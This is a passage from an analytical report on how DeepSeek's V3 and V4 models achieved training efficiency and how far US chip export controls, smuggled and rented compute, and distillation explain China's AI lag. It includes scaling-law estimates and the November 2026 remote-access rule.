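V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It does this with a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, each layer has one large network that processes every token. In all but the first three of its 61 layers, V3 replaces this with 257 small networks, the experts. One of them processes every token, and a router chooses eight of the other 256. If u is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer's output is

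u + F_shared(u) + Σ gᵢFᵢ(u)

where the sum runs over the eight chosen experts, Fᵢ is what expert i computes, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The router may favour a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips wait. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but the penalty also makes the model worse. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an alternative, in which each expert has a bias that counts only when the router makes its choice. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones.

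Latent attention reduces how much a model has to store while people use it. Attention is the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token it computes a key, which later tokens use to judge whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The model keeps all of these in a store, the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, and with a key and a value of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead computes

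c = W_down·h

where h represents the token and c has only 512 numbers. Two more matrices reconstruct the keys and values from c when the model needs them. With another 64 numbers to record the token's position, V3 stores 576 numbers per layer. At two bytes each and 61 layers, this comes to 70 kilobytes per token.

Other developers also had ways to shrink the cache. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, shares keys and values between heads and needs 516 kilobytes per token. The cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 in Llama, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

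V3 does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits had been usual. This halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed. But an 8-bit number of the kind V3 uses cannot exceed 448, and the smallest one above zero is about 0.002, so the program has to rescale everything to fit. If a matrix contains one value of 1,000 and the rest are near 0.001, scaling it so that the largest value becomes 448 turns the others into about 0.00045, which rounds to zero. V3 therefore rescales in small groups, so that an outlier distorts only the values in its own group. The groups are 128 numbers for the data passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters.

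The chips also add up 8-bit products with too little precision, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. V3's program moves the running total to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

The fourth technique reduces the time lost to communication between chips. Each layer's experts are spread across 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back. This took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek's scheduling program, DualPipe, pairs two batches of data so that the chips process one while the other is in transit, which can nearly halve the total time. Sending and receiving still occupies 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip.

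V3's router also limits each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers, because links inside a server are about four times as fast as links between servers. A token is sent to each of those servers once, and the fast internal links then carry it to the right chips. Eight experts chosen at random would be spread over 5.3 servers on average, so the limit removes at least a quarter of the traffic between servers.

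### An eleventh of the GPU hours

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for V3, and Meta reports 30.84 million H100 GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B. The hours are reasonably comparable because the two chips do the arithmetic used in training equally fast. The table's training compute figures are estimates from the 6ND rule, where N counts only the parameters used for each token.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
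|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| GPU hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| FLOP per GPU per second | 3.3 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.04 |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful arithmetic per second as Meta's, even though 8-bit numbers should have allowed twice as much. The 6ND rule leaves out part of the computation for attention. With Zhao and colleagues' fuller estimates of 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, DeepSeek's chips did about 7% more per second than Meta's.

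So nearly all of the saving comes from the mixture of experts. The 8-bit arithmetic and the traffic engineering mattered a great deal, because without them a mixture of experts on slow links would have left the chips idle much of the time. But they only brought DeepSeek's chips level with Meta's.

V3 was also at least as good a model as Llama. In DeepSeek's own tests, run before any chatbot training, V3 scored 87.1% to Llama's 84.4% on MMLU and 61.6% to 49.0% on competition mathematics. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text and clearly better at one set of reading-comprehension questions (56.8% to 51.3%). V3's training text contained more mathematics and code than its predecessor's, which probably explains some of this pattern.

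This looks like a compute-equivalent gain of about 11, but the comparison with Llama favors DeepSeek. Meta had considered a mixture of experts but chose the ordinary design because it is simpler and more stable to train. Llama was also five months older, which accounts for a factor of about 1.6 if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A fairer comparison would be with other mixtures of experts from late 2024, but the companies that had the best ones did not publish their training compute.

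### What $5.6 million paid for

V3's well-known cost of $5.576 million is its 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At the same rent, Llama's final run would have cost about $62 million. Pre-training took 54 days and used almost all of V3's hours. The rest went into teaching it to handle longer texts (119,000 hours) and training it as an assistant (5,000 hours).

DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes some of these, so a minimum can be estimated. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training, the new load balancing and another technique on models with 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters, using 540 billion to 1.33 trillion tokens each time. If every comparison took two runs, these tests alone used about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth as much as the final run. The report would not normally include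 tests of failed ideas.

The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, the cluster's 2,048 chips cost about $61 million, before servers and cables. V3 learned some of its reasoning from answers written by an early version of R1, and the total does not seem to include the cost of training that model either. DeepSeek explained the figure clearly, so these omissions don't make it false. But it covers only the cost of repeating the last step once the method is known, so it is a poor guide to what a laboratory must spend to develop that method.

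### Sparse attention and V4

After V3, DeepSeek worked mainly on long texts. In ordinary attention every token looks at all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much attention work. Sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, adds a small and cheap component that first scores how relevant each earlier token s is to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ w_j · max(0, q_j·k_s)

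Here k_s is a short vector describing the earlier token, each q_j is a query vector computed from the current token, and w_j is the weight of that query. The model then runs full attention on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. The scoring still covers every token, but it uses low precision and far fewer numbers than full attention.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines this with compression. Most of V4's layers alternate between two kinds of attention. The first merges every four tokens into one entry and selects the most relevant entries. The second merges every 128 tokens and uses all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, selects 1,024 of 250,000 entries in one layer and uses all of the roughly 7,800 entries in the next. Both kinds also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27%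 of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the storage, even though it uses 49 billion parameters per token, up from 37 billion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compresses the stored context further.

V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is three times as much as V3 and a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B. At V3's training speed, the run would have taken more than five months on 2,048 H800s.

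The smaller version, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token but was trained on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. Its training compute, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, was about a quarter less than V3's. Before further training, it beat V3.2 on most tests, though not on competition mathematics or one of the two programming tests. This approach uses more text in place of compute, and it saves the most compute when people use the model. It suits a company that is short of chips and still has text to spare, though it would suit any company with many users.

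### Which techniques the controls explain

The clearest mark of the controls is that DeepSeek trained V3 without splitting each matrix across the chips in a server. Developers of very large models usually do split them, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, but the chips then have to exchange results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek avoided this in training because it is inefficient on the H800's slower links. Without the splitting, DeepSeek had to save memory wherever it could, for example by recomputing some results instead of storing them. The choice passes the tests for an effect of scarcity quite well, because it saved the input that was short, came after the shortage began, and differed from what a laboratory with full-speed links did.

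The limit of four servers per token is weaker evidence than it seems that chip controls shaped DeepSeek's design. Zhao and colleagues present it as part of the design for the H800, but it reduces traffic on the links between servers, which ran at the ordinary speed for such equipment. An H100's internal links are about nine times as fast as those links, compared with four times for the H800, so the limit would have been more attractive on uncut chips. V4 drops the limit. Its designers found a finer-grained way to overlap traffic with arithmetic, by processing the experts in small groups, one after another. This suggests that the limit was a compromise with the network that DeepSeek preferred to do without.

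The new method in V4 is better evidence. For each token it sends to an expert, V4-Pro does 6hd FLOP of work and moves 3h bytes, where h is the size of a token's representation and d the internal width of the expert. Traffic stays hidden behind arithmetic as long as

C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d = 6,144 FLOP per byte

where C is a chip's arithmetic speed and B the speed of its connection. One gigabyte a second is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP a second. *DeepSeek-V4* gives lower demands on the network as a purpose of the method, and reports that it made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives in general use, after tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Hardly any American laboratory would need a version for Huawei's chips. Huawei's hardware was already a candidate for running DeepSeek's models in 2025, when *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) assessed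 how well they suited it. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on more domestic chips is a major priority.

DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers in training is harder to attribute to the chip controls. Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 and provided software for it, and Zhao and colleagues say only that no open large model had used it in training before V3. The imprecise addition that DeepSeek worked around affects the whole generation of chips, including those sold in the United States. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, directly supports rescaling in small groups, so its designers were developing a similar approach for customers who could buy as many chips as they could afford. Meta used 8-bit training for Llama 4 a few months after V3. A shortage of chips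 may have made DeepSeek more willing to take the risk first.

The controls had the least influence on the mixture of experts, which produced nearly all of the saving. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied it to large language models in 2017. Google built a version with more than a trillion parameters in 2021 and used the design for Gemini 1.5 in early 2024. The French company Mistral, which could buy any chip it could afford, released a mixture of experts in December 2023, a month before DeepSeek's first paper on the subject. DeepSeek's own contributions were to use many more and smaller experts and to balance the load among them without a penalty term in training. Chinese rivals such as Kimi K2 adopted much of this design, but any laboratory that pays for compute would want these improvements.

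Latent attention similarly had a precedent in Shazeer's 2019 proposal to share keys and values between heads, which also aimed to shrink the cache. The H800 has as much memory as the H100, so the only special reason the controls gave DeepSeek to shrink the cache was that it had fewer chips to serve its users. *DeepSeek-V4* explains its work on long texts by the needs of reasoning models and of agents that carry out long tasks, needs that every leading laboratory shares. V3 also learns to predict two tokens ahead, an idea from Meta that lets it write about 1.8 times as fast. V4's optimizer, Muon, came from the speedrun.

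### The case for scarcity and the case against

John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that laboratories adapt to hardware limits "rather than being inhibited by them", and credits memory management and synthetic data for DeepSeek's success.

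The strongest argument that chip controls pushed DeepSeek toward efficiency rests mainly on how it used existing techniques. Mixtures of experts and 8-bit arithmetic were both available by 2023, yet Meta, with far more chips, used neither for its largest model of 2024. DeepSeek used both and wrote its own low-level communication code to make them work together. A company that can order another 10,000 GPUs has less reason to spend its best engineers' time on that work. DeepSeek's engineers also say they shaped the model around the constraints of the H800. Their account is stronger evidence than the usual remark about limited compute in a paper's introduction, because they name the links between GPUs and the design choices that followed.

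The opposing view is that DeepSeek succeeded because it could still get advanced chips despite the controls, and that its thrift predates them. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the idea that the controls backfired and points to gaps in the rules, such as sales after October 2022 of chips that matched US performance. The H800 was one such chip, at least for arithmetic. The commentary cites suspected smuggling too, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) raises the same suspicion about newer chips. DeepSeek also inherited High-Flyer's A100s, which gave its staff years of practice on a large cluster before they trained V3.

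In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS traced DeepSeek's efficiency to its parent, High-Flyer. Trading firms that use machine learning do intense research on unorthodox ways to make data centres faster, and Allen sees that influence in how DeepSeek builds its models. The A100 cluster strongly supports this. High-Flyer chose a cheaper version of the chip with slower connections, and its engineers compensated by writing software that overlapped communication with arithmetic. They reported coming close to the performance of Nvidia's standard system at half the cost. They were working around slow connections to save money in 2021, when no rule required it.

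In a 2024 interview, Liang said that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. A founder has reasons to say this, since it makes the company's finances look good and might influence policy. But it fits with a network built for eight times as many chips as DeepSeek installed. In *Dynamic Precision Export Control*, Yang blames US rules, short supply and Beijing's push towards Huawei's chips for delays to R2, the planned successor to R1. This is weak evidence on its own, because it is an opinion piece.

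The evidence for both views is compatible with a modest effect. The controls probably did direct some of DeepSeek's engineering, mostly towards traffic between chips and later towards Huawei's hardware, and they may have led it to adopt 8-bit training sooner. Overlapping all the traffic with arithmetic saves at most about half the time, and 8-bit arithmetic at best doubles the speed, so the controls led to at most a fourfold speedup, even if DeepSeek would have done neither without them. Filling the network with 16,384 H800s would have given DeepSeek eight times the compute in the same 54 days, about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At $30,000 each, the extra chips would have cost $430 million, and we cannot know whether DeepSeek would have bought them all. If it had, it could have used the same techniques on them.

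## How far behind Chinese laboratories are, and why

The savings at DeepSeek, a single company, do not show how far the export controls have held back Chinese AI as a whole. That depends on how much compute Chinese laboratories can use and how long they take to match their American rivals' capabilities. Researchers can only estimate both, and their estimates for 2026 differ a good deal.

### Counting the chips

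Estimates of China's share of AI compute differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, counting only chips they are known to own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

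Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, puts the total including these chips at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One H100-equivalent is the amount of 8-bit arithmetic an Nvidia H100 can do per second. The table shows where the compute comes from.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
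|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, although the second writer admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

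The most quoted figures come from Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View. In May 2026 they estimated that China has an eighth of the AI compute of the United States, that its models are only six to eight months behind, and that its laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. The estimates followed a week-long visit by a group of American writers and researchers to 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. Huxiu published an abridged translation of Azhar and Petrovic's account as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026).

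These three figures are not equally well supported. Azhar and Petrovic made the compute estimate themselves, and it is close to the other counts. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is an eighth of the world's compute rather than of America's. If US laboratories could use all the rest, they would have about six times as much as China. Epoch AI's customs figures give a ratio of about seven. Azhar and Petrovic took the lag from other people's estimates. They calculated the factor of 4 to 7 from the other two figures, and it depends heavily on an assumption about algorithms.

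Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to US export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion that year and American ones $285 billion, according to Azhar and Petrovic. The controls may have caused some of that difference, since investors have less reason to fund a company that cannot buy chips. But even without the controls, Chinese laboratories would probably have had less compute than American ones.

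### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure a lag is to find the American model that a new Chinese model matches, then count the months since the American model came out. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

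The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. It then fits θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. V4-Pro's estimated odds of solving a given task were about a twelfth of those for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison.

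DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only about two months. They differ from CAISI's estimate because of the choice of tests. V4-Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it did not choose them because V4-Pro did badly on them. V4-Pro's scores on public tests probably overstate its ability, since developers can tune their models to those tests, deliberately or not.

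In July 2026, the gap between Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 and the best American models varied by test. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applied Epoch AI's method to early results and placed K3 between two older OpenAI models, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The gap was under two months on another popular index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. K3 was much weaker than the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for those models.

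Forecasting when a Chinese laboratory will match a leading model gives a longer lag than counting back to the models it has already matched. By extending Moonshot's past progress, scaling01 estimates that the company will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after that model's release in April 2026. The backward count leaves out Mythos Preview's large lead over earlier models because Moonshot's K3 was nowhere near matching it. One strong Chinese release could overturn this forecast.

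A gap measured in test scores is harder to interpret than one measured in months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's yearly AI Index. That gap could take a few weeks or most of a year to close, depending on how fast scores on those tests are rising.

The founder of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, seems to be more pessimistic about China's position than most outsiders. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that he put the lag at six to 18 months and blamed limited computing power, not a lack of talent. These remarks are not well attested, since they came from private meetings with investors and spread through posts on Chinese social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, cites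 Bloomberg as reporting that Liang was frustrated to see the comments made public and put the funding round on hold. He therefore probably said something of the kind, but the exact numbers remain unconfirmed. Liang was also raising money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to blame a shortage of them.

### From a compute deficit to a lag

Scaling laws make it possible to work out roughly what lag a compute deficit should cause:

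lag in years = ln(compute deficit) / ln(yearly growth)

The deficit is how many times more compute the leader has. The yearly growth is the growth in the leader's effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that compute for frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If we round this to four and multiply it by the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms from the first section, effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year.

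If Chinese laboratories have an eighth of the compute and equally good algorithms, the lag should be

ln 8 / ln 12 = 0.84 years

or about 10 months. This assumes that their compute also grows fourfold a year. A laboratory whose compute was frozen would have only the threefold gain from algorithms, and would need

ln 8 / ln 3 = 1.9 years

to reach today's frontier. By then the frontier would have moved on. The frozen laboratory would start 10 months behind and lose nearly seven more months every year.

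A lag of seven months is shorter than the formula predicts. Effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 12 a year, or about 4.3 in seven months, so a laboratory seven months behind has about 4.3 times less effective compute than the leader. Chinese laboratories have eight times less actual compute. They would therefore have to be getting about twice as much (8/4.3 ≈ 1.9) out of each unit of compute as American laboratories do at the same date.

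Azhar and Petrovic get a higher figure partly because their calculation holds training efficiency constant. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms don't improve, an eightfold deficit in compute should cause a lag of 18 months, so a lag of seven months looks much more impressive. They also assume that about half of China's compute goes to serving customers, and compare the rest with American compute in 2023, almost all of which went to training. This roughly doubles the deficit. The table gives the extra efficiency that each lag implies under each set of assumptions.

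| Lag | Eightfold deficit, algorithms improve | Sixteenfold deficit, algorithms improve | Eightfold deficit, algorithms constant | Sixteenfold deficit, algorithms constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 10 months | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 18 months | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For a seven-month lag, holding algorithms constant gives a factor of 3.6 to 7.1, close to the published range of 4 to 7. This is a fair estimate of how much better Chinese methods are than the American methods of seven months earlier. But American laboratories also improved their methods in those months, so about half of the 3.6 is progress that everybody made, and only the remaining factor of 1.9 could be a Chinese advantage.

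The sixteenfold deficit is also a doubtful comparison for 2026, because American companies now use much of their compute to serve customers too. The figure would be right if the share of compute China devotes to training were half the American share, but nobody outside the companies knows those shares.

By the same arithmetic, an eightfold compute deficit is too small to explain a lag of 18 months. Chinese laboratories would also have to get only a fifth as much out of their compute as American ones, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's results. Liang may have been thinking of a single laboratory, whose deficit can be much larger than the country's. Azhar and Petrovic point out that five companies dominate American training compute, while China's smaller supply is divided among many. A laboratory with equally good algorithms but a fortieth of the leader's compute would be about 18 months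 behind.

Uncertainty about the number of chips matters as much as the choice of formula. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million H100-equivalents, the rest of the world would have only 3.2 times as much compute as China. The formula would then predict a lag of under six months, and a seven-month lag would imply no extra efficiency. At the bottom of the range, the extra efficiency would be a factor of 2.4. A factor of two is a reasonable central estimate, but the data do not rule out there being no advantage.

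Comparing individual models avoids having to count a whole country's chips, but the compute estimates are uncertain and the result depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6.8 times the rough figure for V4-Pro in the previous section. Eight months of general progress account for a factor of about 2.1, which leaves a factor of 3.3. Another pair gives a much larger gap. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145 on Epoch AI's index after about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released that month, scored 147 after an estimated 5 × 10^26, about a hundred times as much compute for two more points. That ratio doesn't apply to American laboratories in general, since GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

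### Where the extra efficiency could come from

Export restrictions and tighter financing led Chinese developers in general, not only DeepSeek, to concentrate on efficient computation, according to a review from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026). *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who gives the same explanation for forms of attention that need less compute.

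The timing fits this explanation moderately well. According to Azhar and Petrovic, the American lead in compute grew from threefold in 2023 to nearly eightfold at the start of 2026. If Chinese and American algorithms had been equally efficient, the expected lag would have grown from about five months to ten, but Epoch AI's average and CAISI's estimate suggest it stayed near seven or eight. Chinese laboratories therefore seem to have become more efficient relative to American ones while their compute disadvantage grew. Azhar and Petrovic also say that methods spread quickly in China, where most laboratories publish their work and researchers often change employers. Moonshot was using latent attention within about a year of DeepSeek's first paper on it. But other things changed in the same years, including access to American models good enough to be worth copying.

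Critics of the scarcity account most often cite restricted chips that reached China anyway as the explanation. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. It also found a mismatch in trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is enough to run a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling.

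There is strong evidence that many restricted chips reached China, but the totals are uncertain because they rest on trade data and private sources. Customs categories mix AI servers with ordinary ones, and countries record the origin of goods differently, so a mismatch between their trade records doesn't always indicate smuggling. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single alleged smuggling plot.

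For most of this period, US rules did little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, and the chips they rent tend to be newer and faster than those they can buy. Rented chips are probably more useful for the largest training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. It doubts that they are much use because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the data centre can do the whole run and send back only the finished model.

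Smuggled and rented chips cannot by themselves account for the factor of two, because the counts behind the eightfold deficit already include them. Without them, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.4 million, which by the formula would lengthen the lag by about three and a half months. They could explain the extra efficiency only if their true number were well above the estimates.

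### Training on American models' outputs

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, could explain the extra efficiency even if Chinese methods have not improved, because counts of Chinese chips leave out the compute used to build the American models. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, published an advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have collected outputs from American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as saying that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

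According to the advisory, Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, and DeepSeek used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own scientific work.

Some distillation quite likely took place. Three agencies put their names to specific claims about companies and models, and Anthropic had separately reported tracing such activity to Chinese laboratories. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much harder to assess, because someone would have to show how good the models would have been without the American outputs, and they couldn't do that with a count of queries. The agencies also have an interest in the matter, as does the Chinese government in denying it.

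Distillation may contribute less than the advisory implies. It works mainly in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write code or use tools. It does not replace the trillions of tokens of pre-training, and it cannot supply a method for running a mixture-of-experts model on slow links. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so Fable 5's outputs can have influenced only the end of K3's training. In April 2026 the White House science adviser wrote that distillation does not let foreign companies reproduce the full capabilities of the original models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

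On the other hand, V4-Pro nearly matched American models on well-known tests of mathematics and science but did much worse than them on unpublished ones, a pattern that distillation would produce. A model that has learned from a stronger model's answers may do well on familiar kinds of question and worse on new ones. But tuning to public tests or a shortage of compute for training on long and unusual tasks would produce the same pattern. scaling01 notes that on one index Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since the second half of 2025, and lists distillation as one possible cause. Another possible cause is that catching up is easier than leading, because the leaders have already shown which directions work.

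None of these studies separates distillation from better engineering, so the factor of two is an upper estimate of what scarcity-driven methods contributed, if the chip counts are about right. It also includes any effects of distillation, general imitation and errors in the counts. DeepSeek's work shows that some of it came from better engineering, but even if all of it did, the expected lag would have fallen only from ten months to seven.

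### The November 2026 rule

The United States has since restricted remote access, one of the largest sources of Chinese compute. The Commerce Department's bureau for export controls announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main parts. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-owned companies "significant" compute. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 H100s reach this threshold. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for qualifying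 American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Within days, Tencent and Alibaba said delays were likely. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He expects it to affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Both statements are forecasts, and neither company has yet reported a late model release.

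Lenders and suppliers reacted more concretely. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Chinese-made chips cannot fill the gap quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips.

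The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much the rule could lengthen the lag. Rented chips abroad supply about 30% of the compute available to Chinese companies, by an estimate that Kok and colleagues cite. Losing all of it at once would lengthen the lag by ln(1/0.7)/ln 12 years, or a little under two months. The rule could have a larger effect by slowing later growth in compute. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that rented compute would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If Chinese compute stopped growing, the lag would increase by nearly seven months a year. That is an extreme case, because Chinese factories will keep making chips and some licences may be granted.

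The rule is in one respect a better test of scarcity than the earlier controls, because it has a clear starting date and affects Chinese companies unequally. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who expects Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, since they would have to rent from their rivals, while Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have their own data centres in China. If shortage drives efficiency, the start-ups should now save more compute than the big companies. If they stayed close to the frontier because of rented chips, they should fall behind.

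Two things will complicate the comparison. Chinese companies were already rushing to secure capacity abroad before the November rule, so some may have enough for months. Nvidia has also stopped shipping its H200 chips to China, and Beijing has held back approval for about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong, so a slowdown in 2027 would not be due to the rule alone.

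## Whether limits on compute would have stopped past improvements

The lag formula assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year, regardless of the supply of chips. That would be wrong if progress in algorithms depends on compute. With fewer chips for experiments, researchers might miss some ideas. A limit could also make the ideas they do find less useful, because an idea that saves a lot of compute in a very large training run may save hardly any in a small one.

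### The cost of finding an idea

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how much compute it took to discover new training methods. Barnett listed 36 pre-training methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The table gives five examples. Its last column shows the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations per second. One H100 performs about 1,000 trillion.

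| Method | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
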